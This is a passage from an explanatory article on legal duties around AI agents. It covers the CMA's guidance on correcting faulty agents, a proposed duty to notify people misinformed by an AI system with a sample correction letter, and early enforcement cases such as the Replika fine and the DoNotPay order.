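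The CMA tells businesses to fix a faulty agent quickly, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. Its examples of a fix are better prompts and workflows. These help future customers, but a customer who was already given wrong information may still believe it. The business may have to compensate her, though she is unlikely to ask if she doesn't know about the mistake.

None of these duties clearly fits the Philadelphia tip, which named nobody and had nothing to do with a contract. The case for a broader duty is that often only the organisation knows about the mistake. The usual objections are that constant notices about trivial errors would teach people to ignore them, and that admitting a mistake invites a lawsuit. To meet the first objection, the organisation should have to tell a person only if she could still act on the information, or if someone else holds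 false information because of the mistake. This rule would cover the tip but not a typing error in an email. The risk of a lawsuit is mainly a reason to make the duty compulsory, so that careful companies are not the only ones that take that risk.

Suppose Harbour Foods' agent gave 23 applicants wrong information about working hours. The company could write:

> **Correction: our AI system gave you wrong information.** On 12 November our AI system told you that the warehouse planner job has no night shifts. In fact, planners work nights one week in four. We found the mistake on 16 November and have corrected the system. It had told 22 other applicants the same thing. If you turned down other work because of this, or no longer want the job, please call Claire Nolan on 01 555 0142. If you withdraw, we will delete your application unless you ask us to keep it for other jobs.

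### Enforcement so far

There is little enforcement to report, mainly because the rules are new. Article 50 has applied for four months, which is a short time for an authority to investigate a company, hear its defence and fine it. Several US state laws don't take effect until January, and the companion chatbot laws of New York and California are only about a year old. The CMA's publication on agents is guidance, not an enforcement case.

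Some better-known cases rest on older, more general laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. The authority objected to Luka's legal basis for using personal data, its inadequate privacy notice and its lack of age checks. That year the US Federal Trade Commission also finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the limits of its legal services.

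Neither case was about a missing AI notice, so we can infer little from them about how authorities will treat one. But the DoNotPay order required the company to contact the people it had already misinformed, a step the CMA's guidance leaves out.

Companies may be breaking the rules even when regulators issue few fines. New York City's enforcement agency missed most of the potential problems that the state comptroller's staff found in employers' bias audits. An authority that relies on complaints is even less likely to learn about missing AI notices, because people who never learned they were talking to software have no reason to complain.

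People who suspect they are dealing with an agent should ask directly, save the answer and note the date. Jake Moffatt could prove what Air Canada's chatbot had told him because he had kept a screenshot. Someone who talks to an agent by telephone usually has no such record and depends on the company to keep one and hand it over.
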